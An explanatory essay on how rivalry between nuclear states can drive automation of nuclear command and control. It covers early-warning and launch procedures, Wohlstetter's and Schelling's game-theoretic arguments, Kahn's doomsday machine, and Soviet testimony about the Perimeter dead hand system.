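# How rivalry between nuclear powers can push them to automate nuclear command and control

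## Nuclear command and control, and the claim that rivalry automates it

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications by which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders to its forces. In designing this system, every nuclear-armed state faces what specialists call the always/never dilemma, because its weapons should always launch when the proper authority orders it and never otherwise. Arceneaux (2023) explains in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that extra layers of authorisation protect against an unwanted launch but slow the response to an attack, while arrangements that speed up the response remove some of that protection.

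Parts of nuclear command and control have been automated for decades. Some scholars argue that competition between nuclear powers can push them to automate more of it. In their view, a state watches a rival's forces, doctrine and technology, begins to doubt that it could retaliate after a first strike, and automates to restore that ability. How alarming this is depends on which tasks the state automates.

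### From detection to launch

The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems and a projected cost of $154 billion to sustain and modernise them from 2025 through 2034. Russia runs a network of comparable age and size. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes China's system as simpler, with less old hardware to replace, and India's and Pakistan's as smaller and closer to the political centre. American documents use the abbreviation NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) uses "command and control" for the exercise of authority over the weapons and "NC3" for the equipment, facilities, procedures and people through which that authority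 works.

Responding to a nuclear attack takes five steps: detecting the attack, assessing it, deciding how to respond, transmitting the order, and launching. A long-range missile from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that. To fire before the warheads arrived, the United States would have to complete all five steps in that time. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates that the president would have less than 10 minutes of that time.

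Detection is almost entirely automated. American infrared satellites pick up the heat of a rocket launch, and ground radars track the missile in flight. Software filters the signals and automatically raises an alert when they cross a preset threshold, although Saltini and colleagues add that in the American system two independent kinds of sensor must register the threat first. People choose the thresholds. A sensitive setting produces more false positives, or warnings of an attack that is not happening, while a strict setting produces more false negatives, or failures to warn of a real attack. A state confident that it could survive a first strike can tolerate a missed warning more easily than a state that expects to lose its forces or its leaders in the first half hour.

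The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* describes how machines and people assess an alert. Software calculates trajectories, likely impact points and time to impact. Computers also merge the sensor data with intelligence and put the result on automated displays. Staff confirm this result by voice conference with the sensor sites, and the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian aerospace defence command, judges whether North America is under attack.

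Designers can easily build an assessment into what looks like a report of detection. In 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported five American missiles that did not exist, and its screens flashed the word "launch". The watch officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, put the odds of a real attack at about even and reported a malfunction. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) points out that the satellites had actually measured a flash of light. If the screens had shown "flash" instead, Petrov would have had to infer for himself whether it was a launch, which would have taken him a little more time.

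In the United States, only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces the first written form of this rule to a 1948 National Security Council paper, and the Department of Defense reaffirmed the rule in 2024. The president hears the assessment in an emergency conference, picks from prepared war plans or, if there is time, asks for a new one, and proves his identity with codes on a card he carries. Russia, India and Pakistan spread the authority more widely. Russian procedure requires the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff to act together, and India and Pakistan have command authorities led by their prime ministers. According to the public record, no machine makes this decision in any of these four countries.

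Decision-support software, which sorts data, assesses threats or proposes options, still shapes the choice a human makes. American command centres already use it to set out options and their consequences. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. In 2003, American crews operating Patriot air defence batteries in the Iraq war shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues recount that in both cases the operators had the final say on firing and trusted mistaken signals from their automated radars. A rule requiring a human decision would therefore not have prevented either shootdown.

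After a leader gives an order, machines again handle much of the process. Software composes the authenticated message, very-low-frequency transmitters send it to submerged submarines, and relay aircraft replace ground stations that an attack has destroyed. In 1968 the United States began using the Strategic Air Command Control System, which needed a person to start it but could then deliver the order even if the command centres were destroyed.

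Crews still control launch. If ground crews cannot fire American land-based missiles, people aboard an E-6B aircraft can fire them remotely. The automated steps are mostly preparing the missile and guiding it in flight. The United States and Russia can each reportedly retarget their missile forces in about 10 seconds, and a ballistic missile steers itself after lift-off.

### How far automation can go

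"Automating nuclear command" may therefore mean something as ordinary as cleaning up a radar signal. More extensive automation includes software that declares a probable attack, software that recommends a response, and networks that pass on an order without people relaying it. A dead hand system goes further by launching retaliation, or passing on the authority to launch it, when it detects an attack and loses contact with the leadership. Most accounts of the Soviet Perimeter system describe a version that still left the last step to duty officers. A fully automated system would detect an attack, decide to retaliate and fire with no human action at any point. No public evidence shows that any state has fielded one.

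Two further distinctions help place a system on this range. The first is the human's role. A step with a human in the loop cannot proceed until that person acts, while a step with a human on the loop proceeds unless that person stops it. A supervisor who has only two minutes, and a display that reports high confidence, may rarely intervene. The second is the type of software. Most automation in nuclear operations has followed fixed if-then rules that engineers wrote by hand, so it is predictable in expected situations but performs poorly in novel ones. Machine learning derives its rules from examples, and there are none for the most important judgment in the sequence, because nobody has data on what reliably precedes a surprise nuclear attack. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a learning system could flag unusual activity but could not learn the signature of a first strike.

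### The ability to retaliate, and ways of protecting it

Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. A rival can threaten this capability through counterforce, an attack on the enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities, or through decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off the leaders who could order retaliation. The Department of Defense counts command centres among typical counterforce targets, so a single strike could attempt both. A state whose missiles survive an attack may still be unable to retaliate, because no valid order would reach them. Arceneaux makes this point against the many scholars who treat a secure second strike as easy to obtain.

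A state that worries about this has several options that need no new automation. It can put missiles on submarines or mobile launchers, harden its bunkers, or keep a command post in the air. The United States always has an E-4B command aircraft ready to take off within minutes, and it varies the base at random. A state can also adopt launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack and before the warheads arrive (American texts often say launch under attack). That keeps the missiles from being destroyed on the ground, but the decision to fire then depends on the sensors and a few minutes of judgment.

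A state that fears decapitation, an attack on its leadership, can also turn to predelegation, giving subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons if they cannot reach the leaders. An attacker then gains much less from decapitation, but more people could start a nuclear war. Arceneaux classifies states by whether they pass the ability to use the weapons down the chain of command in peacetime, early in a crisis or late in one. States that wait until late in a crisis are the safest against accidents but the most exposed to decapitation. A dead hand system is a partial substitute for predelegation because sensors and software do some of what a trusted officer would otherwise do.

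### The claim as a chain

Competitive cueing is a convenient label for what the claim describes, though not an established term. It means that a state treats a rival's posture, real or supposed, as a reason to change its own. For such cueing to automate nuclear command, five things have to happen:

1. A rival changes its posture, whether in forces, doctrine or technology.
2. The state notices the change, or infers one that may not have taken place.
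3. The state loses confidence in its ability to retaliate, or fears falling behind.
4. The state chooses automation over other remedies.
5. The rival reacts in turn.

Shanahan gives a current example of how the chain could start. If a state used artificial intelligence to find and track a rival's mobile missile launchers and submerged submarines, the most survivable parts of an arsenal, the rival could lose confidence in its ability to retaliate. This could happen even if the tracking did not work, as long as the rival believed it did. Shanahan also warns that the mere perception that a state is putting AI into its nuclear command could be destabilising.

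The argument is weakest in explaining why a state would choose automation. Fear of a first strike gives a state reason to protect its ability to retaliate, but it could also do that with submarines, airborne command posts or predelegation. To show that rivalry produced automation, one has to explain why the state passed over these alternatives or added automation to them. It may have lacked the money or technology for submarines, or distrusted its officers too much to give them launch authority in advance. Horowitz and colleagues' hypothesis that states with insecure arsenals will accept riskier automation is relevant to this choice.

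Some motives for automation have little to do with any rival. A government that fears a coup may want a small circle of trusted people to control the whole arsenal, and machines make that easier. Old equipment also wears out, and its replacement usually contains more software. If these motives are enough to explain a case of automation, that case is not evidence that rivalry leads to automation, even if the rivalry was tense at the time.

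Whether automation leads to a spiral or a single adjustment depends on how the rival reacts. If the rival also automates, or builds weapons to defeat the new system, the process can repeat. But the rival might instead conclude that a first strike had become hopeless and do nothing further. The automation would then have worked as its builders intended, although the risk of a false alarm would remain.

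### Response to threat and imitation

The third link contains two motives that writing on the subject often conflates. One is a response to threat, in which a state decides it must automate because its rival could disarm it. This motive arises from capabilities such as accurate missiles close to the state's capital, better tracking of its submarines, or missile defences that might stop a weakened retaliation, and the rival need not have automated anything. The other is imitation, in which a state decides it must automate because its rival is doing so. The state may feel this pressure even when its own second strike is perfectly safe.

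Threat and imitation should produce different patterns of automation. A state responding to a threat should automate after a rival gains counterforce or decapitation capability, and should automate the functions where it is most vulnerable: warning if it fears surprise, and transmission or the transfer of authority if it fears for its leaders. In planning papers, its officials would estimate how many missiles would survive and how many minutes they would have to respond. The state should also become less interested in automation once it acquires a different remedy, such as submarines that the rival cannot find. A state imitating a rival should automate after news of the rival's programme, and should copy the same functions whether or not it is vulnerable there. In its planning papers, officials would compare programmes, budgets and speed of decision, and new submarines would make little difference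 to its plans.

Similar systems are weak evidence that one state copied the other, since both may have bought similar software in the same decade because it had become available. Stronger evidence would be officials citing the rival's programme to justify a decision. The strongest would be officials dropping a plan after learning that the rival's programme did not exist.

A rival that automates its planning and launch procedures may become able to strike faster, which makes its automation a threat as well as an example to imitate. Considering whether a state would have accepted a substitute helps to identify its motive for automating in response. A state that would have been satisfied with better bunkers was responding to a threat, while one that would have wanted automation even with better bunkers was probably imitating its rival or had domestic reasons.

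Evidence this good is scarce because the chain runs through the secrets of two governments. States classify how their command systems work because a rival who knows how an order travels also knows where to cut it. Automation is especially hard to observe, since a satellite can photograph a new missile silo but not a change in software. Horowitz and colleagues observe that even a state that wanted to advertise an automated threat would struggle to demonstrate it. Insider testimony doesn't settle the matter either, since former Soviet officials have given conflicting accounts of Perimeter. Well-informed writers also disagree about the present. In 2025 Shanahan, an American lieutenant general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems or formal decision procedures. That same year, Saltini and colleagues judged it highly likely that the integration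 of advanced AI was already under way, which they inferred from American modernisation plans and the nuclear weapons laboratories' work with AI companies. Some of that disagreement may be over what counts as "directly". Even a complete technical description of one state's system would not reveal what its leaders believed about their rival when they ordered it.

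## The 1950s and 1960s: how doubt about retaliation spreads between rivals

Before any state had built a dead hand system, American strategists had worked out why a state might doubt its ability to retaliate and how that doubt could spread to a rival. Much of this work came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that advised the US Air Force. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a warhead to the United States. Most Western commentators still thought a general nuclear war very unlikely because the two powers, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had compared to scorpions in a bottle, could destroy each other.

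### A second strike has to be built

Wohlstetter (1958), an analyst at RAND, attacked this assumption in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. He argued that deterrence depends on what a state would have left after an attack, and that owning nuclear weapons does not guarantee that any would survive. One obsolete bomber carrying one old atomic bomb could destroy many modern aircraft and missiles on the ground. Comparing the size of two arsenals is therefore a poor way to judge whether either side can deter the other.

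The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that attacking the United States would be folly even if the Russians had 10,000 missiles and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten old bombers. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even if each bomber had its own shelter, built to survive anywhere outside a bomb's crater, it would have about one chance in a million of surviving an attack on that scale.

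Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear. It must be affordable and safe to operate in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defences, and destroy its targets even if they are sheltered. A force that fails at any of these does not retaliate, and an intelligent enemy will concentrate on the hurdle the force is least able to clear.

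Receiving the decision to retaliate is the hurdle that matters most for automation. Submarines and airborne bombers are good at surviving an attack because they move and hide, but they rely on long-distance radio and communication centres, which an enemy can jam or destroy. A state that scatters its weapons to protect them may therefore make them harder to command.

Wohlstetter also described a case of the imitation discussed in the previous section. After Sputnik, the United States decided to station Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe. He thought the plan appealed to people because it answered Soviet rockets with American ones. The missiles would stand close to the Soviet Union, apparently without blast shelters, and their use of liquid oxygen made them slow to launch. They would be of little use for retaliation but could do a great deal in a first strike, so Soviet leaders might take them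 as a sign that the United States meant to attack first.

His warnings about the 1960s rested on forecasts of Soviet forces, and he admitted that such matters were "wildly uncertain". His account of what retaliation requires did not depend on those forecasts.

### Protection against surprise raises the risk of accident

Keeping a force on alert, dispersing it and moving it around all help protect it from surprise attack, but Wohlstetter warned that all of these measures make an unintended war somewhat more likely. Equipment can fail, someone low in the chain of command can act alone, and a government can misread an ambiguous signal when it has little time to decide.

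His main example was the procedure for launching bombers on a warning that might be false. Under the American "fail-safe" rule, bombers took off but turned back unless they received a specific order to continue, so they would come home if the radio failed during a false alarm. The alternative was to tell them to continue unless recalled, in which case a radio failure could start a war.

Suppose 500 bombers take off on a false alarm and each has a 0.1% chance of missing the recall message. The chance that at least one flies on is about 39%, and over five such alarms it rises to about 92%. This calculation assumes the failures are independent, but Wohlstetter also concluded, without giving figures, that repeated false alarms would make accidental war nearly certain.

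A dead hand system reverses the fail-safe rule, because it treats silence from the leadership as a reason to retaliate. Missiles make the problem harder, because nobody can reliably recall them after launch.

### Schelling's burglar

Wohlstetter said that two powers able to disarm each other would be like gunfighters in a Western, for whom shooting first is the only reasonable hope of survival. The economist Thomas Schelling analyzed how fear would develop between such powers in a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

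Schelling imagined going downstairs at night with a gun to investigate a noise and meeting a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But the burglar may think Schelling is about to shoot, or that Schelling expects him to shoot, and so on. Either might fire in self-defence, even though the other was also thinking only of self-defence.

A simple game with invented losses makes the problem precise. Each state either strikes or waits, and the table gives one state's loss for each combination of choices.

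| | Rival strikes | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| State strikes | 75 | 50 |
| State waits | 100 | 0 |

Peace brings no loss and is the best outcome for both states. Let *p* be the probability that the rival strikes. Waiting has an expected loss of 100*p*. Striking has an expected loss of 75*p* + 50(1 − *p*), or 50 + 25*p*. Striking has the lower expected loss when 100*p* > 50 + 25*p*, or *p* > 2/3. A state that wants peace will therefore attack if it is more than about 67% sure that its rival will.

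If the rival can retaliate even after a surprise attack, the state loses 80 by striking first and 90 if both strike, while the other losses stay the same. The state should then strike only if 100*p* is greater than 80 + 10*p*, so the threshold for *p* rises to 8/9, or about 0.89. A state that protects its own forces therefore makes its rival less tempted to strike, which gives the state less reason to fear the rival. Some temptation remains, because a state certain of being attacked would still lose 90 by striking and 100 by not striking.

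### When fear multiplies

Schelling found that the burglar's logic does not make small fears grow when both players are fully rational. He gave each player a known probability of attacking through madness or mistake and worked out what the other should do. In the first version of the game above, if that probability is 20% on each side, both players know that both are well below the 67% threshold, so they wait and the risk does not change. If one side's probability is 70%, the other should strike, and the first player, expecting that, should strike too. The players' reasoning about each other either leaves the original risk unchanged or makes war certain.

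Fear of attack can build gradually between people who might shoot out of nervousness. Schelling showed that it can build the same way between calm, rational governments that rely on imperfect warning systems. When a government thinks an attack has become more likely, it accepts more false alarms to miss fewer real attacks. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival reason to accept more false alarms too.

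Whether this process settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts. If each side's chance of attacking rises half a point for every one-point rise in the other's, an initial one-point increase on one side eventually leaves that side up by about 1.33 points and its rival up by about 0.67. In general, the process settles if the product of the two response rates is less than one, and the adjustments keep growing if it is more than one.

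This is competitive cueing in its most basic form, and it can happen without either side becoming more hostile. Both would be safer if they agreed to make their warning systems less sensitive. Schelling saw that such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because sensitivity depends partly on how much evidence a government decides to demand in a future emergency, which inspectors cannot check the way they can count radars. Automation would put some of that decision into software, but a rival could verify it only if it could examine the software and trust that nobody would change it.

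### What a better command link is worth

The same kind of arithmetic shows why an insecure state might want to automate the transmission of orders. A rough measure of its retaliation is:

expected retaliation = warheads × share surviving × chance that the order arrives

Suppose a state has 1,000 warheads, 20% of them would survive a first strike, and the order to retaliate has a 50% chance of getting through. The state can then expect to retaliate with 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 100 warheads. If automation raises the chance of the order getting through to 90%, the expected number rises to 180 without any new missiles.

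The average of 100 warheads understates the problem. If the whole force depends on one order, this state is equally likely to retaliate with 200 warheads or not at all. The one-in-two chance of no retaliation may tempt an enemy considering a first strike. Automation that is 90% reliable cuts that chance to one in ten.

A state with a secure command system gains much less. If its orders already have a 95% chance of arriving, raising that to 99% adds 0.04, a tenth of the insecure state's gain of 0.4. It probably also has more surviving warheads. If 600 of its 1,000 survived, its expected retaliation would rise from 570 warheads to 594, which is unlikely to change an enemy's mind.

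Both states would take on the same risk of accident. Suppose the automated system has a 0.1% chance each year of triggering falsely, and nobody can stop it once it does. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one false trigger is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%. If the rival builds a similar system, the chance that at least one misfires is nearly 6%. The insecure state might accept the 3% risk because automation would make its deterrent much stronger, but the secure state would gain almost nothing by taking the same risk. Horowitz and colleagues make this comparison without numbers, arguing that insecure states will tolerate riskier automation.

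These figures also make the always/never dilemma from the previous section measurable. The chance that a valid order arrives measures "always", and the chance of a false trigger measures "never". Horowitz and colleagues take the dilemma from the political scientist Scott Sagan, who considered it effectively impossible for an organisation to meet both demands in full. Better engineering can sometimes improve both. For example, a second independent sensor might do so if it replaces guesswork with evidence. But once designers have made the easy improvements, a rule that releases weapons on less evidence will usually respond to more false alarms as well as more real attacks.

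### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, described an extreme form of automatic retaliation in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He supposed that, for perhaps $10 billion, a state could bury a device that could destroy all human life and connect it to a computer and hundreds of sensors around the United States. If the sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil, the computer would set off the device without a human order, and no one could stop it. Air Force Magazine reprinted the passage in 2014 as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*.

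Barring coding errors, Kahn's doomsday machine would be an almost ideal deterrent to direct attack, because any Soviet leader who ordered an attack would be killing his own population. Kahn used the machine to show what was wrong with such a deterrent. Deterrence could still fail, and the machine would then kill too many people, too automatically. Giving human leaders control of the trigger would not satisfy him either, because he doubted that any government would spend billions to give a few individuals that power over the world.

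Kahn also joked about how a rival would react. In a variant he called the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, the computer would follow world affairs and enforce a published list of acts forbidden to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union would see the machine as a threat and rush to copy it, and the two governments would race to publish their lists first. The lists would almost certainly conflict, since each would probably begin by forbidding the other side to build a doomsday machine.

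Kahn expected neither superpower to build a Doomsday Machine, because both had too much to lose and practical people dislike a device aimed at their own population. He was still sure of this in 1961, according to an essay by Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND colleague, published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW. A dead hand system that launches ordinary missiles is closer to a less extreme invention of Kahn's, the Homicide Pact Machine, under which a failure of deterrence would automatically lead each side to destroy the other. Kahn found this arrangement more worrying in one respect, because some people no longer considered it bizarre.

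In *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn compared nuclear crises to chicken, a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The Globe and Mail's *Who's the chicken in Trump's high-stakes game?* quotes his advice that a skilful player should arrive drunk, wear very dark glasses, and throw the steering wheel out of the window once the car is moving fast. The other driver then sees that his opponent can no longer swerve, so he has to swerve himself.

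Chicken differs from the surprise-attack game in its worst outcome. In chicken, both drivers fare worst if neither gives way, so a driver can gain by throwing out his steering wheel. A state facing surprise attack fares worst if it waits while its rival strikes, and seeing that its rival has lost control of its weapons may give it a reason to strike. Even in chicken, according to Kahn, the other driver must be watching and must not throw out his own wheel at the same moment. Automated retaliation meets the first condition poorly because, as Horowitz and colleagues argue, a state may be unable to show its rival that it has given up control. This matters most for governments that want to use automation for coercion.

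### What the models leave out

In these games, each state is a single player that knows what it wants. Real governments consist of ministries, armed services and crews, and Schelling acknowledged that no government has a firm plan for every contingency or complete control over a crisis. He sketched one way a group could spread fear even if all its members were rational. If officials vote on whether to attack and each has a different threshold for alarm, more of them vote to attack as the threat grows, and the chance of an attack rises gradually.

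Organisations also have interests, and an argument for protecting forces could easily become an argument for buying more of them. Wohlstetter had warned against treating deterrence as a contest in numbers of weapons. But when the Air Force Association's magazine presented his essay to its readers in 1959, its article, now listed as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, concluded that deterrent strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal".

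The accident figures are even less certain than the figures for retaliation. No one can confirm a false-trigger rate of 0.1% a year by watching a system for a few decades. A system with that rate has a 97% chance of running for 30 years without a false trigger, but a system with ten times that rate still has a 74% chance. Officials can therefore learn little from a clean record about which kind of system they have. Horowitz and colleagues add that safe operation depends at least as much on bureaucracy as on engineering, which a fixed annual rate does not capture.

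Schelling assumed that both players knew *p*, the basic probability of attack on each side, but real leaders have to guess it and can guess wrong. In the first game above, a government whose rival has a 20% chance of striking should wait, but it will attack if it believes the chance is 70%. Wohlstetter found the opposite mistake among Western analysts, who assumed that Soviet planners would choose the kind of attack the West was best prepared to meet. Schelling cautioned that a theory of rational conflict might be a good approximation of real behaviour or a caricature of it.

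The models also do not show that a frightened state should choose automation. The state with 1,000 warheads could get the same expected retaliation of 180 warheads by raising the share that survive from 20% to 36%, without changing its command system. The formula does not explain why the state would prefer automation to that, or to the airborne command posts and predelegation that the United States used.

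Some remedies require the rival's help. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, a 1960 essay reprinted in 2005, Schelling argued that a state could take its own military posture seriously and still work with its enemies to improve it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* he had compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. By the same reasoning, a rich state might pay to improve a poorer rival's warning system, because a rival with inadequate warning is more likely to attack by mistake. Schelling added that some technical improvements could backfire. A new warning system might make an attack launched on a false alarm more likely if it raised the marginal cost of detecting real attacks more reliably.

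## The Soviet Union to 1991: fear of decapitation and the Perimeter system

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union had more than 7,000 strategic nuclear weapons, but some of its experts doubted that it could fire more than a small fraction of them after an American first strike. Part of its response was Perimeter, the closest thing to a dead hand system in the public record.

Much of the evidence comes from interviews with retired Soviet generals, missile designers and party officials. John Hines, an American analyst who had studied Soviet forces for the US government, conducted them between 1989 and 1994. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collected the testimony for the Pentagon, and *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) compared it with American intelligence estimates. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S.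 Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) points out that such testimony suffers from the passage of time and selective memory. The witnesses largely agreed that they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first.

### What Soviet planners feared

Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on strategic weapons, told Hines that the accuracy of American missiles may have been the most important factor in Soviet calculations. A warhead needs to be very accurate to destroy a hardened silo or bunker, but not to destroy a city, so Kataev and his colleagues concluded that the United States meant to disarm the Soviet Union. They estimated that accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s.

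General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the Strategic Rocket Forces' control systems, gave Hines and colleagues a longer list. It included additional Minuteman missiles, missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and flying command centres. He had also noticed that American silos were less well protected than Soviet ones, and assumed this was because their missiles were meant to fire first. Wohlstetter had warned in 1958 that Soviet leaders might draw this conclusion from the poorly protected missiles planned for Europe.

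In 1980 President Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which revised American nuclear targeting. According to Hines, American officials deliberately leaked its main points to strengthen deterrence by letting Soviet leaders know that American missiles threatened what they valued most, including their personal power. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1990), a panel that reviewed American intelligence for the president, found in *The Soviet "War Scare"* that Soviet military intelligence read the directive as preparation for a "sudden preemptive strike".

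Short flight times added to the fear. In late 1983 NATO began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany. By the board's account, Soviet planners calculated that these would cut Moscow's warning of a first strike to about eight minutes, compared with about 30 for missiles launched from the United States. The Pershing II's range of 1,800 km was too short to reach Moscow from its planned sites, but Warsaw Pact sources credited it with a range of 2,500 km and a warhead that could penetrate the ground. Kataev reasoned that since the missile could not reach most Soviet silos, its only possible target was the leadership.

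The Soviet Union began work on Perimeter before Directive 59 and the Pershing II, so neither can explain why it started. Kataev dated the first designs for the system's command rockets to the mid-1960s, and Korobushin said that a version existed by 1977. The directive and the missile could have given Soviet leaders reason to finish the system, or to switch it on in a crisis. The earlier causes were the growing accuracy of American missiles and the weakness of the Soviet command network.

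### A command network that might not survive

Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had headed the Rocket Forces' committee on science and technology, told Hines that only one military cable connected Moscow with the Far East. He calculated that after a full-scale attack the Soviet Union could launch 2% of its missiles. The Rocket Forces' research institute estimated 10%. General Andriian Danilevich, who directed the writing of the General Staff's main work on strategy, said that planners thought 10% of the original arsenal would be enough to cause unacceptable damage. Soviet retaliation would therefore have been barely adequate by the institute's estimate, and a fifth of what was needed by Kalashnikov's.

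In Danilevich's history of the command system, engineers worked on the two halves of the always/never dilemma in turn. They first tried to ensure that nobody could launch a weapon without permission, then turned to what he called "the opposite question" of how to guarantee that the weapons would launch when ordered. They sent commands automatically over several channels at once, including telephone and radio, and later added rockets that could transmit the order from space.

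Strict political control made the second problem harder. The board believed that no more than three political leaders could authorise nuclear use, and it found no evidence that they had delegated this authority to the General Staff. If they died or failed to act, the missiles would probably stay in their silos.

These leaders were also unlikely to decide quickly. Igor Illarionov, a longtime aide to the defence minister Dmitrii Ustinov, recalled that neither Khrushchev nor Brezhnev wanted to take the decision alone, and that assembling the other top officials would have taken hours. In a 1972 exercise, Brezhnev had to press a button to order retaliation for a simulated American strike that had killed 80 million Soviet citizens. Danilevich remembered him trembling and asking more than once whether this was definitely an exercise. Between November 1982 and March 1985, three general secretaries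 died in office.

Korobushin was more confident about timing. Satellites would report a launch about 30 minutes before impact, and radar would confirm it with about 14 minutes left. If the leaders took 10 of those minutes to decide, they would have less than three minutes to spare, because the order would take 13 seconds to reach the launch sites and the missiles would need another 60 seconds to get ready. A missile that could hit Moscow eight minutes after launch would kill the leaders before their 10 minutes were up.

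Perimeter supplemented other Soviet protections, including hardened silos, bunkers for leaders and preparations to launch on warning. The board suspected that Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, was hinting in his published articles at some predelegation to his own staff, but no such change followed. Mobile missiles might have reduced the need for a last-resort command system. Kataev said that the government decided to develop them in 1965, but that Defence Minister Andrei Grechko then blocked the rail-based version, delaying it by 10 to 12 years.

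Hines also found that much Soviet weapons production had little to do with the United States. Kataev described a factory director who asked Ustinov to take a few dozen missiles that the army did not need, because otherwise the director could not feed his workers. Such pressure explains the number of missiles better than it explains the command rockets, which addressed a specific weakness that Soviet experts had measured.

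### How Perimeter worked

The best-known description comes from Valery Yarynich, a colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces who worked on Perimeter and later spoke to Western researchers and journalists. In his version it operated in six steps:

1. During a crisis, the high command activated the system, which was normally off.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they found any, the system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked.
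4. If the links worked and no further signs of attack appeared within a set period, perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, the system stood down. Its designers assumed that in this case commanders were still alive and could give the order themselves.
5. If the links were dead, launch authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
6. Those officers could then launch the command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

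Soviet witnesses said in the interviews that the rockets stood near the missile fields in silos built to withstand about 3,400 pounds per square inch, more than twice the minimum Korobushin gave for ordinary Soviet silos. Engineers also shielded them against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. Each rocket sent orders to a particular group of missiles, and planners assumed crews would already have re-aimed those missiles from American forces to economic targets. Kataev said leaders who were still alive could also launch the rockets directly if they had too little time for normal procedures.

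The interviewees rarely distinguished between the rockets and the automatic trigger that would launch them. They called the trigger the Dead Hand and disagreed about whether it ever entered service.

| Witness | Position | How the trigger worked | Did it enter service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | Responsible for Rocket Forces control systems | Light, radioactivity and overpressure together would launch the rockets, with nobody pressing a button | Yes, and it was still in place in 1992 |
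| Kataev | Central Committee adviser | Leaders removed a central block, after which local sensors could launch each rocket | Yes, by the early 1980s |
| Danilevich | General Staff adviser on doctrine | Sensors would detect a massive strike | No, because it might start a war by accident |
| Surikov | Deputy director of a missile research institute | Seismic, light and radiation sensors would launch the rockets if leaders were dead or cut off | No, because the chief of the General Staff rejected it |

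Viktor Surikov's account is the hardest to reconcile with Korobushin's. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed the trigger, and that his institute's director and the party secretary for military industry had approved it. He said Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Months before Surikov spoke to Hines, Korobushin had told Hines that the trigger existed and worked. If Surikov was right, the military rejected a more automatic system that the missile industry wanted.

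Danilevich's account was not entirely consistent. He first described a missile that would launch after seismic readings showed a massive strike, but a few minutes later said that the idea "was not developed in practice". He objected that "automation is automation" and that a mistake could start a nuclear war.

Hines concluded that the Soviet Union very probably deployed the command rockets by the mid-to-late 1970s. The trigger had reached the design stage and perhaps a prototype, but he could not establish that it had ever entered service. Later accounts date Perimeter's entry into service to 1985. Yarynich's description offers a plausible way to reconcile much of the testimony. The government may have rejected a fully automatic trigger but fielded a version that left the final step to duty officers. Danilevich and Surikov would then be right about the rejection, and Korobushin and Kataev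 would be right that some version was in service. But Korobushin and Kataev would also have been wrong to leave out the duty officers, which would be a surprising error for someone in charge of control systems.

The witnesses also differed on what would set off the trigger, which affects the risk of an accident. Korobushin said it would take a combination of signals, while Kataev listed light, seismic shock, radiation or atmospheric density as if any one might be enough. An earthquake can shake a seismic sensor but does not produce a flash or radioactivity, so requiring several signals makes a false trigger much less likely. When Hines asked about earthquakes, Korobushin answered only that the system was off except in a crisis. That leaves fewer days on which an accident could happen, but a crisis is also when people would be most likely to believe a false alarm.

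### Why the Soviet Union kept it secret

Kahn's doomsday machine could deter an attack only if the enemy knew about it. The Soviet Union told nobody about Perimeter, which makes sense if the system's main purpose was to influence Soviet leaders. Yarynich explained that a leader who received an uncertain warning could activate Perimeter and wait. Nothing would happen if the warning was false, and retaliation could still follow if it was true, even if the leader was dead.

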